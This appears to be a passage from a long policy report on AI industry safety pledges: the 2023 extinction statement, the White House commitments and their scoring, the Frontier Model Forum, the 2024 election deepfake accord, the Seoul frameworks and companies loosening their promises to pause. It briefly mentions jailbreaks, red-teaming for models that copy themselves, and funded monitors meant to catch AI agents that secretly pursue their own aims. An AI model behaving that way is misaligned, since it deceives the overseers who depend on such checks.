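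The British case is stronger. On 26 October the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, also quoted the sentence in full, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023). He said that people need not lose sleep over the risk and that some experts thought it would never materialise. But he argued that leaders had a duty to act when "so many of the biggest developers of this technology themselves warn" of such dangers. He gave the signers' identity as a reason for policy, and it is hard to imagine him citing the pause letter's signers in the same way.

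In the same speech he announced an AI Safety Institute, a government body that would test new models, and said that Britain would not "rush to regulate". The signers had little basis for claiming that he had ignored them, since they had not said what a global priority should involve.

A week later Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Fortune (2023) reported that a draft of the joint communiqué described AI as capable of "catastrophic harm" and raised particular concerns about cybersecurity and biotechnology. Sunak (2023) listed the results in his closing speech, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*. All the countries represented, including the United States and China, had signed a declaration on the risks and agreed to support a scientific report led by Bengio. A smaller group of governments and companies would work together on testing models before release.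 Sunak mentioned the danger of losing control of AI but not the May statement. Bengio had signed that statement, but as a Turing Award winner he would have been an obvious choice to lead the report anyway.

MIRI's *The Problem* reports that UN secretary-general António Guterres also spoke of researchers "declaring AI an existential threat to humanity". That is close to the statement's message, but by then many scientists had separately said similar things.

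### What else was pushing governments

The heads of the three companies had been making their case in person for weeks before the statement. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei met President Joe Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris in early May 2023. Altman then told a Senate hearing that advanced AI needed regulation, two weeks before the statement. On 24 May, six days before it appeared, all three met Sunak in London, as the British government announced in *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). They discussed existential threats, according to Fox Business' *British Prime Minister, AI company leaders vow to work together*. After the meeting, Sunak publicly acknowledged that danger for the first time, as Silicon UK's *Downing Street Acknowledges 'Existential' Risk Of AI* noted. Britain already had a taskforce on AI safety, which Sunak could use as a basis for the new institute.

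Millions of ordinary people were also using chatbots, and Sunak had an assessment of AI risks from the British intelligence agencies. These other influences make it difficult to credit any particular policy to the 22-word statement on extinction.

The organisers claimed more in *AISN #28*, the Center for AI Safety's review of the year, which said the statement had "significantly affected the thinking of top leaders" in the United States and Britain. As evidence it cited Sunak's reply that his government was "looking very carefully at this", and a reporter's question to the White House press secretary about the statement. These show that both governments had noticed the statement, but not that either one changed its mind.

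The statement probably made it easier for officials to talk about extinction. Sunak and von der Leyen could attribute the alarming claim to hundreds of experts, and the sentence was short enough to read aloud. But Britain would probably still have held a summit and started testing models if Hendrycks had never sent his emails.

### Distraction, hype and vagueness

Critics of both texts said talk of future catastrophe distracted from harm AI was already doing. The linguist Emily Bender, responding to the May statement, wrote that people should worry about the "real harms" companies were causing and "not abt Skynet", the murderous computer in the Terminator films. Computer Weekly reported that speakers at a Royal Society event made a similar complaint the day before Sunak's speech. One of them, Ben Brooks, was head of policy at Stability AI, whose chief executive, Emad Mostaque, had signed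 the May statement.

Hendrycks replied that dealing with present harms was crucial, and that governments should also prepare for worse ones. In The Spokesman-Review's *AI poses 'risk of extinction' on par with nukes, tech leaders say*, he said the danger was "currently underemphasized relative to the actual level of threat". The complaint fits the pause letter less well. Its signers asked about propaganda and lost jobs before they asked about losing control of civilisation, and the first work in their footnotes is a paper Bender co-wrote. Many of the people Struckman and Kupiec interviewed had signed the letter because of present harms.

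Other critics accused the companies of promoting themselves, since a product that could end humanity would have to be very powerful. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* treated the statement as hype. In testimony to Canada's parliament (openparliament.ca), David Krueger, an AI professor who had a role in the statement, called the idea of a corporate publicity stunt "demonstrably false", because researchers had worried about extinction for decades before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. He acknowledged that chief executives might sometimes exaggerate to sell a product. His reply establishes that the worry began with researchers, but Altman, Hassabis and Amodei could still have had commercial motives for repeating it.

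The charge of vagueness is the hardest to answer. Meyer argued that the lack of detail must have appealed to the companies, whose leaders could advertise the power of their technology without limiting their own options. Hendrycks defended the statement by saying that people had to acknowledge the stakes before they could discuss policy usefully, and he hoped it would prompt ideas. That order is reasonable, but the companies gave up nothing by signing, and each could go on building stronger models without contradicting the text. Nobody can use the statement to hold them to anything, except perhaps their admission that the risk is real.

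### The 2025 call for a prohibition

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another short statement, but this time the signers demanded a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans. They wanted the ban to last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". They proposed no time limit, so they were asking for much more than the six-month pause of the 2023 letter.

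The first signers included people from well outside the field. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Bengio and Hinton alongside the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and five Nobel laureates. Prince Harry and his wife, Meghan, also signed, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Center for AI Safety called this the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

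The organisers named no head of a frontier developer among those first signers. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had agreed in 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but a prohibition would have stopped work at their own companies. The list grew from about 15,000 names on the first day to 134,015 by August 2026. It is unclear whether the head of any frontier developer has signed since.

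## The White House commitments of 2023 and the Frontier Model Forum

In July 2023, less than two months after the statement on extinction appeared, seven American AI companies made eight promises to the White House. Nine more companies had joined them by July 2024. Unlike the signers of the extinction statement, these companies promised some fairly concrete actions, such as attacking their own models to find dangerous flaws and guarding the models against theft. Four researchers later looked for public evidence that the companies had followed through, and found it for about half of what they had promised. The six highest scorers were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that four of the signers founded within days of making their promises. It is much harder to tell whether the promises or the Forum changed how any of these companies behaved.

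### What the companies promised

The commitments fill about three pages of the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), under the headings of safety, security and trust.

| | Heading | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety | Have staff and outside experts attack models to find flaws (red-teaming), covering misuse, harm to society and national security |
| 2 | Safety | Share information about risks with other companies and governments |
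| 3 | Security | Protect the weights of unreleased models from hackers and insiders |
| 4 | Security | Reward outsiders who find and report flaws |
| 5 | Trust | Help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, for example with watermarks |
| 6 | Trust | Publish reports on new models' abilities, limitations and safety tests |
| 7 | Trust | Give priority to research on bias, privacy and other risks to society |
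| 8 | Trust | Build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer |

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

Some of these commitments are much more specific than others. For red-teaming, the companies listed five areas that needed significant attention, including whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon and whether it could copy itself. In the seventh commitment, they promised to protect children but did not say from what or how. The eighth describes work that most of them would have wanted to do for commercial reasons. They said they were making the commitments "immediately" but set no date for finishing anything. The companies were also already doing some of what they promised. OpenAI, for instance, had brought in outside experts to attack GPT-4 before its release in March 2023.

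The first seven signers were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed on 12 September 2023, as the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple followed on 26 July 2024.

### The scope clause

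Five of the eight commitments (the first and the third to sixth) applied only to models or systems "within scope". In July 2023 that meant models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the text gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of the frontier. These five commitments therefore did not apply to any released model when the seven companies signed.

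For the September signers, the White House changed the clause to cover models more powerful than the signer's own most advanced one. Suppose a single number could measure a model's power, the industry's best model scores 100, and a company whose best model scores 60 releases one that scores 80. The July wording exempts the new model and would let the company keep releasing models just behind the leaders without ever having to test one, while the September wording covers it. But if the company next releases a cheaper model that scores 75, both versions exempt it, even though it is stronger than anything the company had when it signed.

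The change mattered because few of the September signers were trying to build the industry's strongest model. Neither version included a way to measure whether one model was "overall more powerful" than another, so each company could decide for itself.

### From promises to scores

The most thorough check on the signers is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase from the White House text, and scored all 16 companies on each one. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had done what the indicator described. They ignored leaks and press reports. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship model.

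Under the third commitment, on protecting weights, there are three indicators:

1. Does the company store and work with the weights in a secure environment?
2. Does it have a programme for detecting threats from insiders?
3. Does it limit access to the weights to people who need it for their jobs?

Anthropic earned the first point for describing security measures for its weights, including controls that require two people to approve access. It earned the second for indicating in its safety policy that it had an insider-risk programme. In the same policy, it discussed tools for managing access but did not specifically say that it restricted access to weights, so it missed the third point and scored 67%. Amazon scored 33%. It had described how it secured weights, but the researchers found nothing about insider threats specific to Nova, its flagship. Adobe scored zero.

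Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI earned two points each on the weights commitment, and Amazon and Google earned one each. The total is 8 of a possible 48 points, an average of 17%, with 11 companies at zero, which matches the paper's abstract. However, the detailed tables also list all three points for Palantir, which would raise the average to 23% and leave ten companies at zero. Either way, this commitment has the lowest average of the eight.

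Two of the researchers scored every company separately. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. Companies earned a point in about half of the final scores, so two people guessing at random would have agreed roughly half the time. The scores therefore depend a good deal on judgement. The researchers blamed much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments.

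### How the companies did

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. No company earned the point for helping citizens to understand AI.

Even the 53% average slightly overstates how well the companies did. They averaged 92% on marking AI-generated sound and images, but half of them had no models that produced either, and the researchers gave those companies full marks by default. Their average on the other 26 indicators was about 47%.

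Some of the other points were easy to earn. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which any customer would want to know. All 16 also earned the point for joining a forum that could share information, because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for giving the government nonpublic information. Both had signed agreements giving the institute access to their models.

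Eight companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders for finding flaws. This is more damaging than a zero on protecting weights, because a reward works only if outsiders know about it, whereas a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its weights.

### What the study cannot show

Only the sixth commitment required public reports, so a company could fulfill several of the others privately and still score zero on them. Adobe, for instance, had its staff attack Firefly, its image generator, but got no point because it was unclear which risks they had covered. Some scores may also be mistaken. The researchers gave Amazon no point for using outside red-teamers, saying they had found no relevant evidence, but noted later in the same table that Amazon had reported using them.

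The scoring could also be too lenient. Wang and colleagues gave companies credit for a helpful step even if they were also doing something that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms makes child abuse harder to detect. Some companies judged themselves more leniently than the researchers did. Meta counted publishing information about its models as sharing information on risks, but the researchers rejected this because they were looking for more than public disclosure.

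The bigger limitation is that the study doesn't show what companies would have done without the commitments. A company that was already paying outsiders to find flaws before it signed would get the same point as one that started because of its promise. The researchers' automated search even looked for evidence from the beginning of 2023, about six months before anyone had signed. They also scored only signers. Neither xAI nor the French developer Mistral had signed in 2023 or 2024, and scoring them on the same indicators would have given at least a rough comparison. In July 2024, MIT Technology Review had asked the first seven signers about their progress, and six replied. It found more progress on red-teaming and watermarks than on sharing information, but its article has the same limitation.

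The researchers made three recommendations for future commitments. Governments should word them precisely, stating the goal and what evidence would show that a company had met it. They should also fit each commitment to the company or its role in the industry, because a company that does little model development has few weights to protect. The White House partly did this in its 2024 commitments on sexual images made without consent, which gave Meta and Microsoft different duties. Finally, the public should be able to check compliance, perhaps through a report from each company six months after signing.

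Such a report would make public much of the information about compliance that companies now keep private. But readers could learn little from it about what the companies would have done without signing, unless each company also recorded what it was already doing when it signed.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Under the second commitment, the companies promised to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing shared safety standards. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023, according to the Forum's *Publications*. This was only days after they made the promise, so they were probably already planning the Forum when they signed. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Those six were still the only members in June 2026, when the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, testified to a committee of the US House of Representatives. Meserole (2026)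 explained in *The AI Security Landscape* that the Forum has a policy against lobbying and mainly funds research, passes on information and publishes guidance.

The Frontier Model Forum's four founders and several philanthropic donors set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* names the philanthropic donors, including Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and the Packard and McGovern foundations, but does not give the companies' share. A non-profit called the Meridian Institute ran the fund at first and made the first grants in April 2024. According to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, the fund would pay only for research on models already deployed. Outside researchers therefore could not use the money to study unreleased models, which can be more capable than any released model.

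The fund invited proposals for a second round in late 2024 and received more than 100. In December 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reported grants totaling over $5 million to 11 recipients. Apollo Research received money to build monitors that could catch AI agents secretly pursuing their own aims, the California Institute of Technology to detect dangerous proteins, and the University of Illinois to test how well agents could carry out cyberattacks. The other recipients were SecureBio, FAR.AI, Faculty AI, FutureHouse, Nemesys Insights, Morgan State University, the University of Toronto and the Institute for Decentralized AI.

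The average award was more than $450,000, compared with about $180,000 in the programme that Musk paid for in 2015. According to Meserole, the Forum had allocated more than $10 million for security research and evaluations by June 2026, about as much as the whole fund was meant to hold. This is the clearest case of cooperation between the companies leading to funding. The sum is still small for companies of this size, and any of them could have paid for the same research alone.

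The fund has also become less independent. When Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Forum took over managing the fund, so an organisation of AI developers now decides which outsiders get the fund's money to study the risks of AI.

In March 2025 the six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to tell one another about three kinds of problem, listed in the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. Vulnerabilities include jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Threats are attempts to break into or manipulate models. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make a chemical weapon.

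Companies have a selfish reason to take part, because a jailbreak that works on one model may work on another. But a member could also learn from its rivals' reports while keeping its own problems quiet. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 said that members had shared all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks, and that this had helped them make their models safer. It did not say how many reports each company had made or name a safeguard that anyone had changed. The Forum also planned to try sharing information with other frontier developers. In June 2026 Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what companies could tell one another under competition and export law.

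By the end of July 2026 the Forum had published 18 issue briefs and five longer technical reports, on subjects such as evaluating models for biological risks and securing AI agents. The Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes its newest work, a scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. The first version is open for comment until 21 December 2026.

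Four of the Forum's five technical reports by then were wholly or partly about safety frameworks, which are companies' published policies on what dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. All six members have one, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). That isn't good evidence of the Forum's influence, because all six had also promised governments, in the Seoul commitments of May 2024, that they would publish one.

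### Does membership explain the higher scores?

At the end of 2024 the Forum's six members averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies, and every member scored higher than every non-member. But membership overlaps almost perfectly with when companies signed the commitments, so the gap may not be due to membership.

| Signed | Forum members | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
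| July 2023 | Yes | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | 74% |
| July 2023 | No | Inflection | 37% |
| September 2023 | No | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | 45% |
| July 2024 | No | Apple | 13% |

Only Inflection signed in the first round without joining the Forum. Its low score is weak evidence that membership mattered more than signing early, because Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024.

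Part of the gap comes from the scoring. Members got one point for sharing information with other companies and another for belonging to a forum that shared information on risks, and the researchers cited Forum membership as the evidence. Removing both indicators for all 16 companies reduces the gap from about 34 percentage points to about 30. The credit is odd because the members did not sign their information-sharing agreement until three months after the study's cut-off, though they may have shared information informally before then.

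The Forum seems unlikely to have produced much of the remaining 30 points. By the end of 2024 it had published eight short briefs and none of its technical reports, and Amazon and Meta had been members for only seven months. Scoring those two companies before and after they joined would be a better test, but the researchers scored each company once.

The members' other advantages seem a better explanation. They were large developers that already published long reports on their flagship models, and the White House had written the commitments with such companies in mind. Four of the six had made the models that the July scope clause named as the frontier. Wang and colleagues also suspected that the first signers' business practices fitted the commitments better. The Forum may have helped its members agree on good practice, but their scores are weak evidence that it did.

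### The 2024 accord on election deepfakes

In February 2024 another group of companies signed a pledge about deepfakes, which are AI-generated images, sound or video that show people doing or saying things they never did. More than 40 countries were due to hold elections that year. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Tech companies sign accord to combat AI-generated election trickery* (2024) reported that 20 companies had agreed to take "reasonable precautions" against deepfakes meant to trick voters. The signers included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X, and the number of signers later rose to 27.

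The companies presented the Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) as a response to that year's elections, so it covered a definite period, unlike the White House commitments. Their eight pledges included detecting and labelling deceptive content, checking their models for election risks, sharing tools with one another, educating voters and being open with the public about what they were doing.

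A year later the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, examined how the signers had reported on their progress. They had been given three chances:

- In May 2024 Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to the signers to ask what they had done, and 85% gave some information.
- In September 2024 the accord's website published progress reports, but fewer than half of the signers supplied one.
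- In December 2024 the Brennan Center itself wrote to all 27, and 12 replied.

Six companies reported at all three opportunities: ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. Across those opportunities, companies covered an average of 66.4% of the eight pledges, according to the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025).

Those figures measure what the companies reported, not what they did. The reviewers accepted the companies' accounts without checking them. Google's rating for its work on public education depended on how much detail it gave. In its progress report, Google said only that it supported media literacy, and it received a partial rating. In its reply to Warner, it described particular programmes and a sum of €25 million, and it received a full rating. The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises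 to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) explains that almost two thirds of the "not met" ratings went to companies that had filed no report. Some of those companies may have done useful work.

Silence is stronger evidence against the companies here than in the White House study, because Wang and her co-authors searched for what companies had chosen to publish. The signers of the election accord had promised openness and were asked direct questions. More than half didn't answer the Brennan Center, but far more of them answered a senator, who could embarrass them in Washington.

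The accord also left out some obvious dangers. The Brennan Center complained that it did not cover AI-generated text, although people had already used chatbots to spread false information about elections. The Center also criticised Meta and Stability AI for signing while continuing to give away open-weight models, because a company cannot stop people from misusing a model that they have downloaded and run on their own computers.

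The Brennan Center found no direct evidence that AI-generated disinformation had changed the result of a major election, but the effect might have been just as small without the accord, so it is unclear from the elections whether the accord worked. The Center recommended that signers of future accords pay into a common fund for independent audits. This would address the problem of unverified claims, as long as the companies did not also choose the auditors.

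### After the executive order

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) stated that the order "built on" the companies' commitments. This is the best evidence that the commitments influenced regulation, although it comes from the administration that arranged both. From the start, officials had described the commitments as a first step towards binding rules, so they may have been planning such rules whether or not the companies signed.

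President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. The commitments did not depend on the order, since the first 15 companies had signed before it existed. The companies had said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force, and the revocation pushed such regulations further off in the United States. But nobody was responsible for deciding when those regulations had arrived, or for asking the companies in the meantime whether they were still complying.

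In March 2025 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed that the 2023 commitments had disappeared from Anthropic's website. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that this "isn't a change in substance" and that the company still followed them, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). In July 2026 Anthropic was still publishing an account of how it met its voluntary commitments. The pledges listed under each practice included the Seoul commitments and the election accord, but not the 2023 White House commitments. Many of the practices are ones the company promised in 2023, so the omission does not mean that it has abandoned those commitments. The White House accord of September 2026 is a separate agreement.

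Anthropic attracted the complaint partly because it had been more open than most companies. Wang and colleagues had recommended Anthropic's tracking page as an example for the rest of the industry. A company that had never published such a page could have dropped its commitments without anyone noticing.

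## The 2024 Seoul commitments and the laws that followed

In May 2024, ten months after the first White House commitments, 16 AI companies made more demanding commitments to the British and South Korean governments. Each promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below limits it had set in advance. Ten of the 16 eventually published a framework, half of them in the last days before the deadline, so this is one of the few joint statements that visibly affected what companies did. But by July 2026, four leading developers had weakened their promises to stop development or deployment when risks exceeded their limits. California and New York legally required developers to publish frameworks, but did not require them to stop. The European Union kept a requirement to stop in a code that companies may decline to sign.

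### What the 16 companies promised

The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments on 21 May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul. The full text is in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, under the title *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Ten signers were North American: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. Neither xAI, Mistral nor any Chinese company had signed the earlier White House commitments.

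One sentence of the text restates all eight White House commitments, in their original order, as "current best practices". Companies that had signed in Washington promised nothing new there. The new part was the safety framework, in which each company had to:

1. assess a model's risks before deploying it and, where appropriate, before and during training;
2. set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless the company reduced them;
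3. explain how its safeguards would keep risks below those thresholds;
4. lay down what it would do if a model reached one.

The companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risks below the thresholds. Yoshua Bengio especially welcomed this promise, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*.

Suppose a company sets its threshold at a model that can guide a novice through making a known pathogen, and tests show that its newest model can do this. The company may still release the model if it adds filters that reliably block such requests. If the filters keep failing, it has to hold the model back. The company chooses the threshold, runs the tests and decides what counts as reliable.

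Companies set very different thresholds for harm. OpenAI's framework treats harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI's threshold is more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and Google's framework gives no figure. An AI-assisted attack that killed 500 people would exceed xAI's threshold for deaths but not OpenAI's.

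The Seoul text also allows the companies' approaches to the commitments, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", to evolve, as long as the companies explain the changes publicly. Those paragraphs include the promise not to develop or deploy, which is in paragraph IV. On a literal reading, a company could drop that promise, publish its reasons and still be honouring the text.

### Who published a framework

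*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), by the independent evaluator METR, notes that three of the signers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had detailed policies before the summit. For the other 13, the promise went beyond existing practice. The deadline was the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025.

The governments appointed nobody to check whether the companies kept their commitments, so a small watchdog group, The Midas Project (2025), did. It graded all 16 companies and concluded that ten, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully kept the promise. Six got an F. Anthropic got the best grade, a B-, and the reviewers thought that even the leading companies had set vague thresholds. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, divided the same results into six companies that had complied,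 four that had partly complied and six that had fallen short. The grades reflect one group's view of what a good framework should contain, but it is easier to establish whether a company has published one.

By December 2025, ten of the original signers had published frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR also recorded which frameworks contained conditions for halting. The last two rows of the table come from METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list of who has published a framework.

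| Original signers | Framework | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon, Naver, xAI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cohere | Yes | No | No |
| IBM, Samsung | Related documents only | | |
| Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | None | | |

All 16 companies had promised to halt both development and deployment in the extreme case, but only six had written conditions for both into a framework. METR recorded only whether such conditions existed, so the six may include companies whose conditions are weak.

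The timing is the best evidence that the Seoul promise made a difference. Naver published its framework in June 2024, and Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs between 3 and 10 February 2025. Some of these companies would probably have written a framework eventually, because customers or regulators would have asked for one, but without the deadline it is hard to explain why five large companies in three countries published so close together.

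The Future of Life Institute's index covers nine developers, seven of which signed at Seoul. By June 2026, five of the seven signers had a framework, while the two non-signers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, had none. But both non-signers are Chinese, and Zhipu (now called Z.ai), a Chinese developer that did sign, also published no framework, so the difference may have more to do with the country than with the signature.

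Nvidia, Magic, 01.AI and MiniMax also signed later. Nvidia and Magic have published frameworks, and METR lists 01.AI and MiniMax among the companies that have not.

### Two disputes over compliance

xAI met the February 2025 deadline with a draft, which applied only to unspecified future models. The company promised a final version by 10 May and missed that date too, as Çelebi reported in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (2025). The version that the Future of Life Institute reviewed in 2026 is dated 20 August 2025, six months after the Paris summit. The reviewers complained that it contained no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about deployment. If they are right, xAI has published a framework without the part that the Seoul text was mainly about.

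Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published its first safety document on the model about three weeks later. A fuller one followed at the end of April. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. They objected to the delay and to how little Google had disclosed about outside testing. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

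Both sides could find support in the text. The signers had promised "public transparency" on how they carried out their commitments, and an explanation of what part outsiders played in assessing risk. But they had set no date for reporting on a particular model. A report three weeks late is of little use to someone deciding on the day of release whether to rely on the model, but Google could say it had reported. Neither government had appointed anyone to settle the question, and the letter had no formal consequence.

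Companies are still the main source of information on whether they follow their frameworks. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed several small lapses from its own policy, such as completing a round of tests three days late (Anthropic, 2026), which an outsider could not have discovered.

### How the promise to halt came loose

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was the first safety framework, and many companies modelled theirs on it. Anthropic described it as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable, but a footnote contained an exception. Williams and Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, trace the exception's history in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic widened it in the policy's second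 version, of October 2024, under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if any other developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

Other companies added similar conditions. In the framework it updated just before the Paris summit, Google warned that whether it adopted the safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta limited access to its riskiest models only as far as was "commercially practicable". In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The Seoul text contains no exception based on competitors' actions.

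These exceptions make sense for a developer in a stag hunt, where holding back is the best choice only if its rival also holds back. But if developers A and B each promise to pause if the other does, both can keep racing for years without breaking their promises. Conditional promises lead to a pause only if one developer pauses first or a third party gets them all to pause together.

Anthropic went further on 24 February 2026, when it published the third version of its policy and dropped the commitment to pause. It now commits itself to a shorter list of safeguards regardless of what its rivals do. The more demanding ones, such as protecting model weights against theft by hostile states, have become recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in the accompanying announcement:

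- Thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high.
- Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
- One company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, had described the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

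Williams and Freund add a fourth argument, that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason to deceive itself. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. Williams and Freund were critical of the new policy at first but became more favourable after reading it more closely, partly because Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised regular reports on the overall risk from its models. Anthropic also promised to try to match any rival whose safeguards were more effective, if the cost was similar. They concluded that it was better to be honest about constraints than to keep a commitment that Anthropic would not follow.

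They still had serious reservations. If a company admits an unacceptable risk in a report and then justifies releasing the model, people will be less alarmed than if it had paused. Rivals might also copy the retreat without publishing reports of their own. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi wrote that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic couldn't.

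The argument about honesty is a persuasive reason to replace a false promise with a true one. But Anthropic benefited from the false promise, because many people believed it and the company did not correct them. If a widely praised commitment turns out to have been conditional all along, readers have good reason to discount the next one.

The Future of Life Institute found that by July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause on their own, in some cases citing competitors. All four are among the six companies in the top row of the table. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. This is a reason for caution about the institute's grades, but it matters less for the finding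 about pauses, which anyone can check against the companies' own documents.

### Two tests in late 2026

OpenAI's framework defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards even during development. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that its coming model, Astra, might reach Critical in cybersecurity. *Path to Astra* confirmed the finding two weeks later. With the right tools, the model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it with stronger safeguards.

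OpenAI publicly admitted to crossing a threshold, which counts against the fear that companies would never do so. It did this even though the new monitoring added about 20% to its computing needs, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). But the company was also rewriting the framework at the time. *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), by the same journalist, covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for the framework in July. OpenAI denied the report. Releasing a Critical model with adequate safeguards is consistent with the Seoul promise, but it was up to OpenAI to decide whether its safeguards were adequate, and its leaders can overrule the internal group that advises them on safety.

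Anthropic provided the second test on 30 November 2026, when it paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could catch up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). The delay is six weeks, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he could extend it in January (Johnson, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). The pause came nine months after the company gave up its commitment to pause, but it applied only to release, not development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still called halting development "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic delayed the release without a written promise to do so, which leaves it free to end the delay whenever it likes.

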